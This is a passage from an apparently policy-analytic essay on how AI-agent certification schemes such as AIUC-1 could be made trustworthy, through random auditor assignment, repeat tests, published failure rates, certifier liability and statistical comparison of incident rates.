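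The package from Gujarat has the best evidence behind it, and a voluntary scheme could adopt it. Suppliers would pay a standard fee into a fund, and the scheme would assign the auditor. This wouldn't be enough for AIUC-1, because AIUC would still run all the technical tests. A second tester should repeat some of them. At BSI's prices for an EU assessment, fully repeating one assessment in five would add about €6,900 to the average bill of €34,273. If the supplier keeps an unchanged copy of the agent, repeating a test is easier than it is for a factory, whose emissions change from week to week.

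If only one certifier used random assignment and repeat tests, it might lose suppliers to a less strict competitor. The corporate security leaders who support AIUC-1 could prevent that by refusing certificates from schemes that lack them.

It would be cheaper for certifiers to publish their failures. They could report how many suppliers applied, failed, gave up or lost their certificate, and what happened after each failed retest. Mindgard, which sells tests for AI systems, found no published procedure for an AIUC-1 holder that fails a quarterly test. Edelman suggested that certifiers should also have to publish complaints. A high failure rate could mean that a certifier is strict or that it attracts poor applicants. But a certifier that had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years would need to explain why there were so few.

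Independence rules are probably the weakest remedy. The draft AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office rules out certifiers that depend on a single company, which would keep a big company from setting up its own certifier. But auditors in Gujarat filed false reports because all their clients wanted lenient ones. An auditor there with 15 factories paying equal fees would easily have passed a similar test, since less than 7% of its income would have come from each. The draft's independence clause also does not address certifiers that sell insurance.

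Edelman also proposed making certifiers liable when they carelessly certify someone untrustworthy. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, which left users little hope of compensation. Suppose a bad agent has a one in ten chance of costing its user 300, and a certifier charges 15 to pass it. If the certifier had to cover the user's loss, it would pay an average of 30, more than its fee. But if users won compensation only four times in ten, it would pay an average of 12, and passing bad agents would be profitable again. This is a real concern because lawsuits against rating agencies and auditors have had mixed results. Liability could also make certifiers charge more or turn away unusual agents, which would hurt new suppliers.

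### Comparing certified and uncertified agents

Incident records could show whether AIUC-1 deserves buyers' trust. Researchers would need to know how many certified and uncertified agents were in use, what work they did and how much of it, and how often they caused losses, including to third parties. They would also have to keep counting agents that lost their certificates, because leaving them out would make the scheme look better than it was.

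Claims on AIUC's own policies can't show how certified agents compare with uncertified ones if those policies cover only certified agents. An insurer that covers both and has no stake in AIUC would have more useful data. If it started charging less for certified agents after several years of claims, that would be good evidence that they are less risky.

Serious incidents may be too rare to show quickly whether certified agents are safer. If they affect 2% of uncertified agents a year and 1% of certified ones, researchers need about 2,300 agents of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. With only 200 certified agents, it would take nearly 12 years. Counting smaller failures, such as unauthorised refunds, would help. If these affect 20% of uncertified agents and 10% of certified ones, about 200 of each would be enough, but the companies using the agents would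 have to report failures that they now write off.

Careful suppliers may be more likely to apply for certification, so a lower incident rate among certified agents wouldn't prove that certification had made them safer. This matters a lot to a legislator who is thinking of making the certificate compulsory, but not to a buyer who only wants to know which agents are safer.

Researchers could test a certificate years before the insurance claims came in by submitting agents they know are bad. The certifier could agree to this in advance without knowing which applicants were fake. In the earlier example, suppliers of bad agents stayed away only if their agents passed less than about 19% of the time. If researchers submitted 15 different agents with serious hidden defects and all of them failed, they could be 95% confident that the pass rate for such agents was below that level. If eight passed,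 buyers would have good reason to distrust the certificate.
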